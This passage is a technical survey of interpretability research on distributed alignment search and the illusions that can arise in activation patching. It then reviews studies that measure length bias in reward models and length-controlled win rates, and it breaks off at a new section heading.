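Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the method with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden neurons,

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

and the output is true when h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. The hypothesis is that the network stores x1 and x2 separately and then combines them. To test it, take the input (0, 1) and replace the stored x1 with its value from the input (1, 1). If the hypothesis is right, the output should change to true.

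Patching the first neuron doesn't do this. It raises h1 from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h2 at 0.94. The total is 1.54, so the output is still false. But the hidden state is the input rotated by 20 degrees, so the researcher can undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate the result again. The state is then (0.60, 1.28), the total is 1.88 and the output is true.

In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it by gradient descent. For a single direction v of length one, the patch is

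patched state = h + (v·s − v·h)·v

where h is the state on the original input and s is the state on the other input. The patch gives the state the other input's value along v and keeps everything perpendicular to v. The training loss is lower when the patched network gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. Researchers usually choose the number of directions beforehand, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns it.

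The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of patches after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on two tasks. In the first, a network was given two pairs of objects and judged whether the pairs were both equal or both unequal, where a pair is equal if its two objects are the same. The hypothesis was that the network first computes whether each pair is equal. In the second, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in one word, and the hypothesized variable was the relation between the two words (a dog is a mammal, for example). On further analysis, they found that the subspace for this relation contained the identities of the two words instead. So even a perfect score can leave open which variable a subspace represents.

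### Three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example of a direction that succeeds for the wrong reason. Their network copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons:

(h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2·h2 + h3 = x

The first neuron is *disconnected*, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Only the third passes the input through to the output. Suppose the original input is 1 and the experimenter copies values from a run on the input 5.

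| Copied from the other run | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the last direction sets the sum h1 + h2 to 5, its value in the other run, and holds the difference h1 − h2 at 1, so h1 = 3 and h2 = 2. This activates the dormant neuron and gives exactly the same output as patching the real signal, even though copying both neurons' full values from the other run has no effect.

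The sum and the difference are coupled variables. On every natural input both equal x, so a state in which one is 5 and the other is 1 is off-support. In terms of these two variables, the output is

(h1 + h2) − (h1 − h2) + h3 = x − x + x

This has the same form as the earlier network in which h1 and h2 cancel. The patch can be described as activating a dormant neuron or as revealing one of two contributions that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this distinction is artificial in the small network because it depends on the choice of coordinates. They think it is less arbitrary in a real language model, where a change of coordinates that removed it would have to mix different components.

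### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little. It is a likely place for the illusion because it has 3,072 neurons and only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from the output.

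They trained one DAS direction there and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then patched along each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. The more a patch lowers the score difference between the right name and the repeated one, the more successful it is. A 100% drop would make the two scores equal.

| Patched part | Fall in score difference | Answers flipped |
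|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly helped the model give the right answer, whereas patching one direction in it removed almost half of the score difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, which fits the three-neuron example. They consider the residual-stream direction a genuine success because other experiments supported its role.

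### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They first argue that the real signal also fails the test of removing the disconnected part. In the three-neuron network, the part of h3's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

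That result depends on leaving this vector at its length of about 0.45, although the patching formula requires a length of one. Rescaling it to length one restores the full effect, giving an output of 5. But the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because its connected part points the same way. So the test can't distinguish the two in this network, where the output depends on a single direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output can depend on up to 768 directions.

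Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the measure can show a large effect even when the model's answer doesn't change. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about half of its score difference but still gives the same answer. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of about 4% as a failure to find anything, since the same method had reached about 85% in a study of the language model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal. A component that removes half of the difference can't flip the answer by itself, but three such components together could.

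Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only insert one answer and would probably not work for other facts. This is a fair criticism of that experiment, but it doesn't explain the gap between −8% and 46.7%. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, they too found a gap, with an IIA of about 4% in the feed-forward layer and 70% in the residual stream.

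The two groups therefore agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, an author of both DAS and the reply, later became a coauthor of the published version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Its abstract now attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS can only rotate the state, so it may miss concepts that don't lie along straight directions. More flexible maps might capture them, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without any limit on the map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof makes a few further assumptions, chiefly that different inputs always produce different states and that each layer has some state leading to each answer.

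This is roughly because such a map can act as a lookup table. If every input produces a distinct state, the map can distinguish all the inputs and send each patched state to one that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map, rather than the network, then performs the computation described by the hypothesis.

Sutter and colleagues tested this in practice on language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the task of identifying the right name. With a flexible map made from an eight-layer neural network, IIA was close to 100% even for untrained models with random weights. With rotations alone, IIA came close to 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it rose during training roughly as the model improved.

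The maps also worked on ordinary test prompts held out from training, so testing on those alone would not have exposed the problem. But the flexible map failed when the prompts used entirely new names. Researchers who use a flexible map should test it on new names or facts and run it on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be, because a rotation may miss information that the network uses.

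### Hidden pathways with a known answer

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful patches used the normal mechanism, so nobody can check a method for finding the others. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, get around this by planting hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

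where x is the input to a later layer and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit stays at zero and the model's answers don't change. If a patch pushes u·x above the threshold, the unit becomes active and can alter the answer.

Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: choosing "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". They then repeated each intervention with the planted pathways switched off. If a successful intervention no longer gave the desired answer, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

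Liu and Chen scored each detection method by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one (0.5 is chance). On the gender task, two common measures of a patched state's distance from natural states scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and they never exceeded 0.62 on the other task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be *closer* to natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small change to the state, whereas the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. Keeping patched states close to natural ones, as several methods in the last section try to do, therefore does not rule out hidden pathways.

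Their own method looks at the later layers instead. For each answer, it records the range in which each later neuron lies on natural prompts that produce that answer. It then repeats the patched run with every neuron clamped to its range and measures how much of the preference for the answer disappears:

(preference before clamping − preference after clamping) / typical natural preference

When the planted pathways took single neurons outside their ranges, this method had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. Those scores are partly a result of the definitions used. If a planted unit is zero on all natural prompts, clamping it to its range switches it off, which is almost how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success.

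The harder case spreads the pathway over 128 existing neurons. Each neuron stays within its usual range, but their values don't naturally occur together, which is again a failure of overlap. Clamping then scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 it scored 0.94 on verbs but 0.54 on gender. Moving the later activity toward nearby natural combinations before clamping it raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and for Qwen's verbs, but left them near chance for gender in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57).

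### Training finds the shortcut

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways of the easily visible kinds, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task got most of their effect from those pathways. For verbs, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. The optimizer uses whatever changes the answer most easily, and the planted pathways were strong by design, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary networks contain comparable shortcuts.

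In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of gender-task successes that depended on the visible pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty worked less well when DAS could not use the directions that carried the normal signal. DAS then succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its remaining successes on the gender task still depended on the visible pathways. A researcher who excludes the obvious directions to look for a second representation of the same concept may therefore find a direction that depends on these pathways instead.

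In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their natural ranges, for any kind of standard patch in any model and task. Liu and Chen then barred DAS from both the main direction in which the states vary and the direction it had found before. In Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes for verbs and 10 of 71 for gender did depend on it, all of them at the last position in the prompt. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody planted a pathway there and later layers may have reacted to the clamping itself.

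The low rates are only partly reassuring. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the successes that used the wrong mechanism and involved neurons with out-of-range values, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations of in-range values. The method also clamps only feed-forward neurons at the last position, so it can miss pathways that run through attention.

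### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares patching each learned direction with patching the entire state at the same place. Patching the entire state involves no training, so its effect can't come from a training objective. Makelov and colleagues' table already contains this comparison, and in both places patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the entire state.

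A little algebra shows what such a result implies. Let Δ be the difference between the two states and w the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the state. If the later layers are approximately linear, the effect of patching the whole state is w·Δ. Any set of perpendicular directions divides Δ into parts that add up to it, so the effects of patching the parts also add up:

effect of the whole = effect of one part + effect of the remainder

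If one part scores 3 and the whole scores 1, the remainder must score −2. Patching only the part has a larger effect than patching the whole because it leaves out the remainder, which would have moved the output back.

Part of a patch can have a larger effect than the whole patch without being a purer version of the concept. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, the two inputs produce states that differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the effect of a change is its dot product with w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, as does patching along Δ. Patching along a direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, because it also moves the second coordinate by 0.35, although that coordinate is the same for both inputs. The remainder of the patch moves the second coordinate back and has an effect of −0.21.

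If θ is the angle between Δ and w, and every pair of inputs has the same w, the best single direction has an effect of

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times that of the whole state. At 45 degrees this is 1.21. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last state before the output, and the formula then gives about 3.3.

A comparison of DAS with whole-state patching covered 90 tasks in 14 models of up to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 task-model combinations, and the median DAS effect for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the effect of patching the whole state.

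The remainder can be negative even when the inputs don't also differ in a second feature that works against the first. In one published benchmark, pairs meant to contrast singular and plural also change the noun ("senators" against "minister"), but Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that change only the number, and DAS still exceeded the whole state in all 84 cases. New names don't solve the problem either, because the excess is usually similar for every name. On prompts about cities and other entities from a separate test set, DAS exceeded the whole state in 223 of the 224 cases where any single direction could.

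### The effect of the training objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so training can push the patch's effect past the one the network itself produces. Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained the directions from the same starting points with a squared error, which is smallest when the patch has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. At the last state before the output, the median effect was then within 3% of that target.

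This shows that the size of a learned effect depends largely on the objective. The second direction doesn't necessarily represent the concept better, since a method trained to reach a certain number will tend to reach it.

In the six smallest models, they examined 18,221 places, each a word or phrase at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant effect in the same direction, whether applied there alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small; the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

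Much of the excess over whole-state patching came from changes in attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns fixed at their values from the unpatched run, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. Liu and Chen's clamping test doesn't cover pathways that run through changes in attention, so its low rates in unmodified models are compatible with these results.

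### A check to report

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned direction:

1. Patch the whole state at the same place, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference, and attribute anything significantly above 1 to the choice of direction rather than to the network.
3. If the reference is not significantly above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

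They also advise repeating the patch with attention frozen. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B receives the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and then has to complete a conclusion about the movie. Effects are measured on a scale where 1 is the effect of replacing the whole review with one of the opposite sentiment.

| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen |
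|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

By layer 10, the network gets little of the sentiment from "cherished", and the learned direction works there mainly by drawing more attention to that word. Someone who tested only the learned direction would still think "cherished" at layer 10 was the most important place within the sentence.

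The reference has limits too. Patching the state at one word also creates an unnatural combination, because the states at the other words come from a different sentence. In one model, patching two words had about 120% of the effect of replacing the whole input. The reference can also be too low if the network spreads the information over three or more parts of the sentence.

A direction can be wrong even when patching it has the same effect as patching the whole state. In the three-neuron network, patching the illusory direction and patching all three neurons both change the output from 1 to 5. The comparison exposes the illusion only if the researcher treats the first two neurons as the whole state, because patching those two has no effect. A larger effect than the whole state's doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine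 scored 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole state.

### What a successful patch supports

An engineer who only wants to control a model's answers can rely on a successful patch for the kinds of input tested, whatever route it uses.

A researcher who claims that the network stores a concept in a certain place needs to compare patching the learned direction with patching the whole state. IIA is a poor substitute for this comparison because it counts only whether the answer flips. In about half of the cases where DAS exceeded the whole-state patch just before the output, its IIA was not significantly higher. If patching the whole state has an effect, something there differs between the two inputs and influences the answer. If it has no effect, the learned direction may have opened a hidden pathway or separated two contributions that normally cancel, and patching alone can't distinguish between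 these explanations.

To claim that a particular direction carries the concept, a researcher needs evidence that doesn't come from training on the answer. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream most changes the later heads' attention to the two names. They did not optimize this direction for the model's answer, yet patching along it reduced the score difference by 111.5%. This supports the view that the later heads use information about the order of the names at that point, although the direction DAS found there had a larger effect (140.7%).

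## How much does length itself raise a reward model's score?

Researchers can study length bias by comparing a reward model's scores for a short and a long version of an answer, without changing the model's internal state. However, the result depends on which words they add.

### Training on pairs of answers

A reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another AI has marked the better one. The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which turns the difference between two scores, R1 and R2, into a probability:

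P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R1 − R2))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the marked choices as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

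Many different scoring rules can explain the same preferences. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that collecting more comparisons does not remove this ambiguity. Suppose that in every pair the better answer has more facts and more words, in the same proportion. A score that counts facts and a score that counts words would then fit the data equally well. Facts and words are less closely tied in real preference data, but length is still partly informative about quality.

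### Early findings

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets: general questions that need long answers (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange, and synthetic conversations. In all three, the human or automatic preference labels favored the longer answer slightly more often than the shorter one. The reward models' scores were much more strongly related to length, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.72.

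| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the third row by grouping answers into 20-token length ranges and comparing scores before and after training within each range. On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement in score came from a shift to longer answers. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the maximum length, so they could not lengthen as much.

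The models in the last row were trained with a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length, instead of with the reward model. Simulated annotators preferred them over the original model about as often as they preferred the ordinary RLHF models over it.

The annotators did not care only about length. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. Answers from the model trained for length were shorter, averaging 118 tokens, but won 56%. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length, which makes it a fat-handed intervention. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetition and led to more descriptive answers. Without that penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

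### Score, preference and usefulness

"The effect of length" can mean three different things:

- the effect on the score: how much higher the reward model scores the longer version
- the effect on human preference: how often people choose the longer version
- the effect on usefulness: how much more the longer version helps the reader

These effects can differ in direction. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, give an example in which GPT-4 and human evaluators compared answers to whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while the humans chose a much shorter one. Human choices are also an imperfect guide to usefulness. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, warn that people who compare chatbots online may focus on surface features and overlook whether an answer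 is factual.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content deserves, so a higher score for a longer answer doesn't prove bias without a standard for what the content deserves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) uses human votes as the standard, so a reward model should choose the longer version about as often as people do. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) uses correctness, so a reward model should pick a correct answer over an incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. If long explanations sway people, a reward model that reproduces their preferences exactly would meet the first standard and fail the second.

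### Four ways to lengthen an answer

Suppose the original answer is "Boil the egg for eight minutes."

| Method | Longer version |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Boil the egg for eight minutes. |
| Padding | Eggs are a popular breakfast in many countries. Boil the egg for eight minutes. |
| Looser wording | What you will want to do is boil the egg for a period of eight minutes. |
| Added detail | Boil the egg for eight minutes, or ten if it is very large, then cool it in cold water. |

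Each of these could be called "the same answer, longer", but a reader would value them differently. Lengthening an answer is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, like lowering total cholesterol without specifying the diet.

Hu and colleagues tested several of these methods with GPT-4 as both the writer and the judge. They split an answer's quality into *desirability*, which includes correctness, consistency and tone, and *information mass*, the amount of information it contains, which they estimated with a measure of entropy. The judge compared each altered answer with GPT-4's ordinary answer, so a win rate of 50% means no preference. Copying an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones. But answers to a prompt that asked for detail won 66% of the time, and concise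 answers won 16%. Adding length can therefore raise or lower the win rate, depending on how the writer does it.

Hu and colleagues also used ten reward models to score concise, ordinary and detailed answers, which averaged 1.16, 3.23 and 4.09 respectively. They describe this as length bias, but the detailed answers contained more information, and human evaluators also preferred them to the ordinary ones. The scores alone can't show that the reward models gave too much credit for length.

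Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a verbose answer has the same problem. The short version lists three benefits of exercise. The long version is wordier, but it also recommends at least 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. In their experiments, models preferred the verbose version 60.1% of the time, and some of that preference may have been for new facts.

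*DynaCF* (2026) presents a reward-model training method that shortens answers by cutting redundant text while keeping the main point. In structured tasks, the method requires each edit to keep every number in the original and rejects edits that share too little wording with it. The results therefore apply to cutting redundant text and don't show how adding detail affects a reward model's score.

### Rewriting an answer twice

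Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed a general method for measuring how a feature of an answer affects its score. Let W be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The estimand is the average of

R(long version) − R(short version)

where the two versions match in everything except length. There are three ways to estimate it:

- The *naive difference* is the average score of the long answers in a dataset minus the average score of the short ones.
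- The *single rewrite* has a language model shorten each long answer and lengthen each short one, then compares the rewrite with the original.
- *RATE* has the language model rewrite the answer again, back to its original length category, and compares the two rewrites.

For a long answer, RATE therefore calculates

R(shortened, then lengthened) − R(shortened)

and for a short answer it calculates R(lengthened) − R(lengthened, then shortened). It averages these differences over the dataset.

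The naive difference conditions on length, so it includes the effects of whatever else long answers have in common. Comparing an answer with a single rewrite of it includes the effect of polishing, because language models tend to fix typos and tidy up the text even when instructed to change nothing else. RATE instead compares two texts that the language model has already polished.

The errors cancel under two assumptions. Let ξ be the other features the rewriter may change, such as spelling, and Z the features it does not change, such as the topic.

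1. After a rewrite, ξ has the same distribution whether the rewriter lengthened or shortened the answer.
2. The score is a sum of two parts, A(W, Z) + B(ξ), so a change in spelling has the same effect on a long answer as on a short one.

For a long answer, the average scores are then

after two rewrites: A(1, Z) + E[B(ξ)]

after one rewrite: A(0, Z) + E[B(ξ)]

Subtracting the second from the first leaves A(1, Z) − A(0, Z), which is the effect of length on that answer. The two E[B(ξ)] terms cancel because the first assumption makes them equal and the second keeps them separate from the effect of length. Reber and colleagues prove that under these conditions the estimate is right on average and becomes more precise as the dataset grows.

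### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a feature that should not affect the score, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One review with typos began with "It" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored "It" and left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2 for starting with a vowel, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 0.

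Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words increased. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

In a second test, on length, Reber and colleagues treated a sentiment classifier as if it were a reward model, because its output should depend on whether a review is positive and hardly at all on how long it is. They selected movie reviews so that length and sentiment were increasingly linked, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate of length's effect rose steeply and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, but RATE's stayed flat and close to zero. At the last setting the data had no overlap, so the adjustment formula would have failed. RATE could still give an estimate because the rewriter produced the missing short positive reviews and long negative ones.

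Reber and colleagues then measured several leading reward models. The naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than RATE's, and the researchers conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from naive evaluations. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct an earlier model's biases, including its length bias. By RATE's estimates, the correction achieved less than it appeared to in the naive comparison.

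### Do the assumptions hold for length?

For length, GPT-4o had to make the answer longer or shorter and change nothing else, but it could not follow this instruction literally. One short answer from a dataset of Reddit explanations listed "smaller form factors" as an advantage of solid-state drives. GPT-4o lengthened it and then shortened it again, and the final version kept an explanation, absent from the original, that these drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices.

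This breaks the first assumption if the rewriter tends to add content when it lengthens an answer and remove content when it shortens one. For example, a reward model might give one point per fact, regardless of length. The rewriter shortens a long answer with six facts by dropping two, then lengthens the result by adding two new ones. RATE compares the scores of 6 and 4 and estimates that length adds two points, when its true effect is zero. If the rewriter had instead added padding that the reward model penalized, RATE would have estimated a negative effect.

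The sentiment test couldn't reveal this problem, because an extra fact about a film's plot shouldn't affect a sentiment classifier but may well affect a reward model.

The second assumption can fail too. Suppose the rewriter adds headings, which raise the score of a long answer by half a point and do nothing for a short one. RATE would then estimate that length adds half a point, even if length made no difference to the scores of the original answers without headings.

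These problems don't make the naive estimates more reliable, because those estimates include differences in content as well as in spelling and style. Reber and colleagues print the scores of eight sampled Reddit answers and their rewrites. The average effect of length calculated from these scores is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with RATE. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect for the whole dataset, but they show how much of an apparent length effect can come from the polishing that happens in rewriting.

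Later work also suggests that adding a feature and removing it don't have equal and opposite effects. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to name behaviors that a reward model favors. They added each behavior to the lower-scoring answer of a pair and removed it from the higher-scoring one. In one of their setups, adding the behavior raised the score 65% of the time and removing it lowered the score 59% of the time, but both happened in only 48% of cases. These tests compared single rewrites with originals, so any general polishing during rewriting would make additions look more successful and removals less so. That fits the gap between 65% and 59% but doesn't prove that polishing caused it.

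Another option is to treat the added content as part of the intervention. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that a different instruction changes what the method measures. On this reading, RATE estimates the effect of whatever GPT-4o does when asked for a longer answer. This effect is well defined for a given rewriter and instruction, and useful to someone who plans to use the same rewriter. But it is not the effect of length alone, and another rewriter could give a different result.

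*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an essay by one of the researchers behind RATE, argues that statistical methods cannot check whether a variable means what its name suggests. People have to judge that by reading samples, and researchers should publish their labeling procedure along with their code. For length, readers could count the facts each rewrite adds or removes, which would show how far the first assumption is from the truth.

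### Current reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem they used an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a more verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). They checked how often each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

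An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was written normally, but usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this sometimes overcorrected. Each verbose answer came from a single rewrite, so the results also include the effects of any other changes the rewriter made.

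The effect measured in the experiment and a simple correlation can even have opposite signs. Skywork-Llama-8B, then the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, was one of those that penalized verbosity, yet its scores correlated positively with length (0.27) across the answers in RewardBench 2. That correlation pools answers to many prompts, some of which need longer answers than others, and good answers may be longer for reasons that merit a higher score. When Fein and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, the correlations were small, averaging 0.10 in absolute value across the five models.

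Small effects of length can still matter in training, because RLHF reinforces whatever raises the score. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Training that took length into account raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so a large improvement did not require longer answers.

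### Win rates at equal length

Developers also want to compare language models without rewarding wordiness. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The resulting win rate is easy to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible.

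Their length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It fits a regression to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + φ·tanh(d/s) + instruction term)

Here *logistic* is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh levels off, each further increase in length matters less. The instruction term accounts for some tasks being harder than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and recalculate the win rate. This brought the baseline's win rates with the two prompts much closer together, to 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

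This method compares a model's longer answers with its shorter ones, so it needs both. Suppose all of a model's answers are at least two standard deviations longer than the baseline's. The tanh term is then between 0.96 and 1 for every answer. If the model wins 73% of the comparisons and we ignore the instruction term, we can estimate only the sum of the model term and φ, which is about 1.

| Model term | φ | Win rate in the data | Predicted win rate at equal length |
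|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| −1 | 2 | 73% | 27% |

The three rows fit the data almost equally well. The actual method includes a small penalty on φ, which favors the first row, so a model that writes only long answers may keep most of its advantage.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for overlap. It gives the possible example of a Llama model that wrote 1,883 more characters per answer on average after training on a stronger model's answers. The model's length-controlled win rate looked too high compared with its results on another benchmark.

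Dubois and colleagues added the penalty because a developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters, so that the regression would attribute the losses to their shortness. When they tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

Even with good overlap, φ covers everything that changes with length, including extra information. Setting d to zero therefore also removes credit for that information. Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of win rate with human choices:

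| GPT-4's answers | Human evaluators | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |

They conclude that length control is unreliable. But their evaluators compared answers of different lengths, while the last column estimates what would happen at equal lengths, so the numbers needn't match. Chatbot Arena voters also compare answers of different lengths, so the adjusted score's high correlation with Arena shows that it predicts those votes well, but not that it correctly isolates the effect of length.

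Collecting answers of different lengths from every model can improve the overlap. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tests models under several verbosity conditions and fits a line to each model's scores and average lengths. It then adjusts every score to the median length of ordinary answers, which is 1,151 characters for its standardized cases. This reduces the need to extrapolate, but the slope of each line still includes the value of any medical content that the model adds when it writes more.

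## Can length bias be removed without removing quality?

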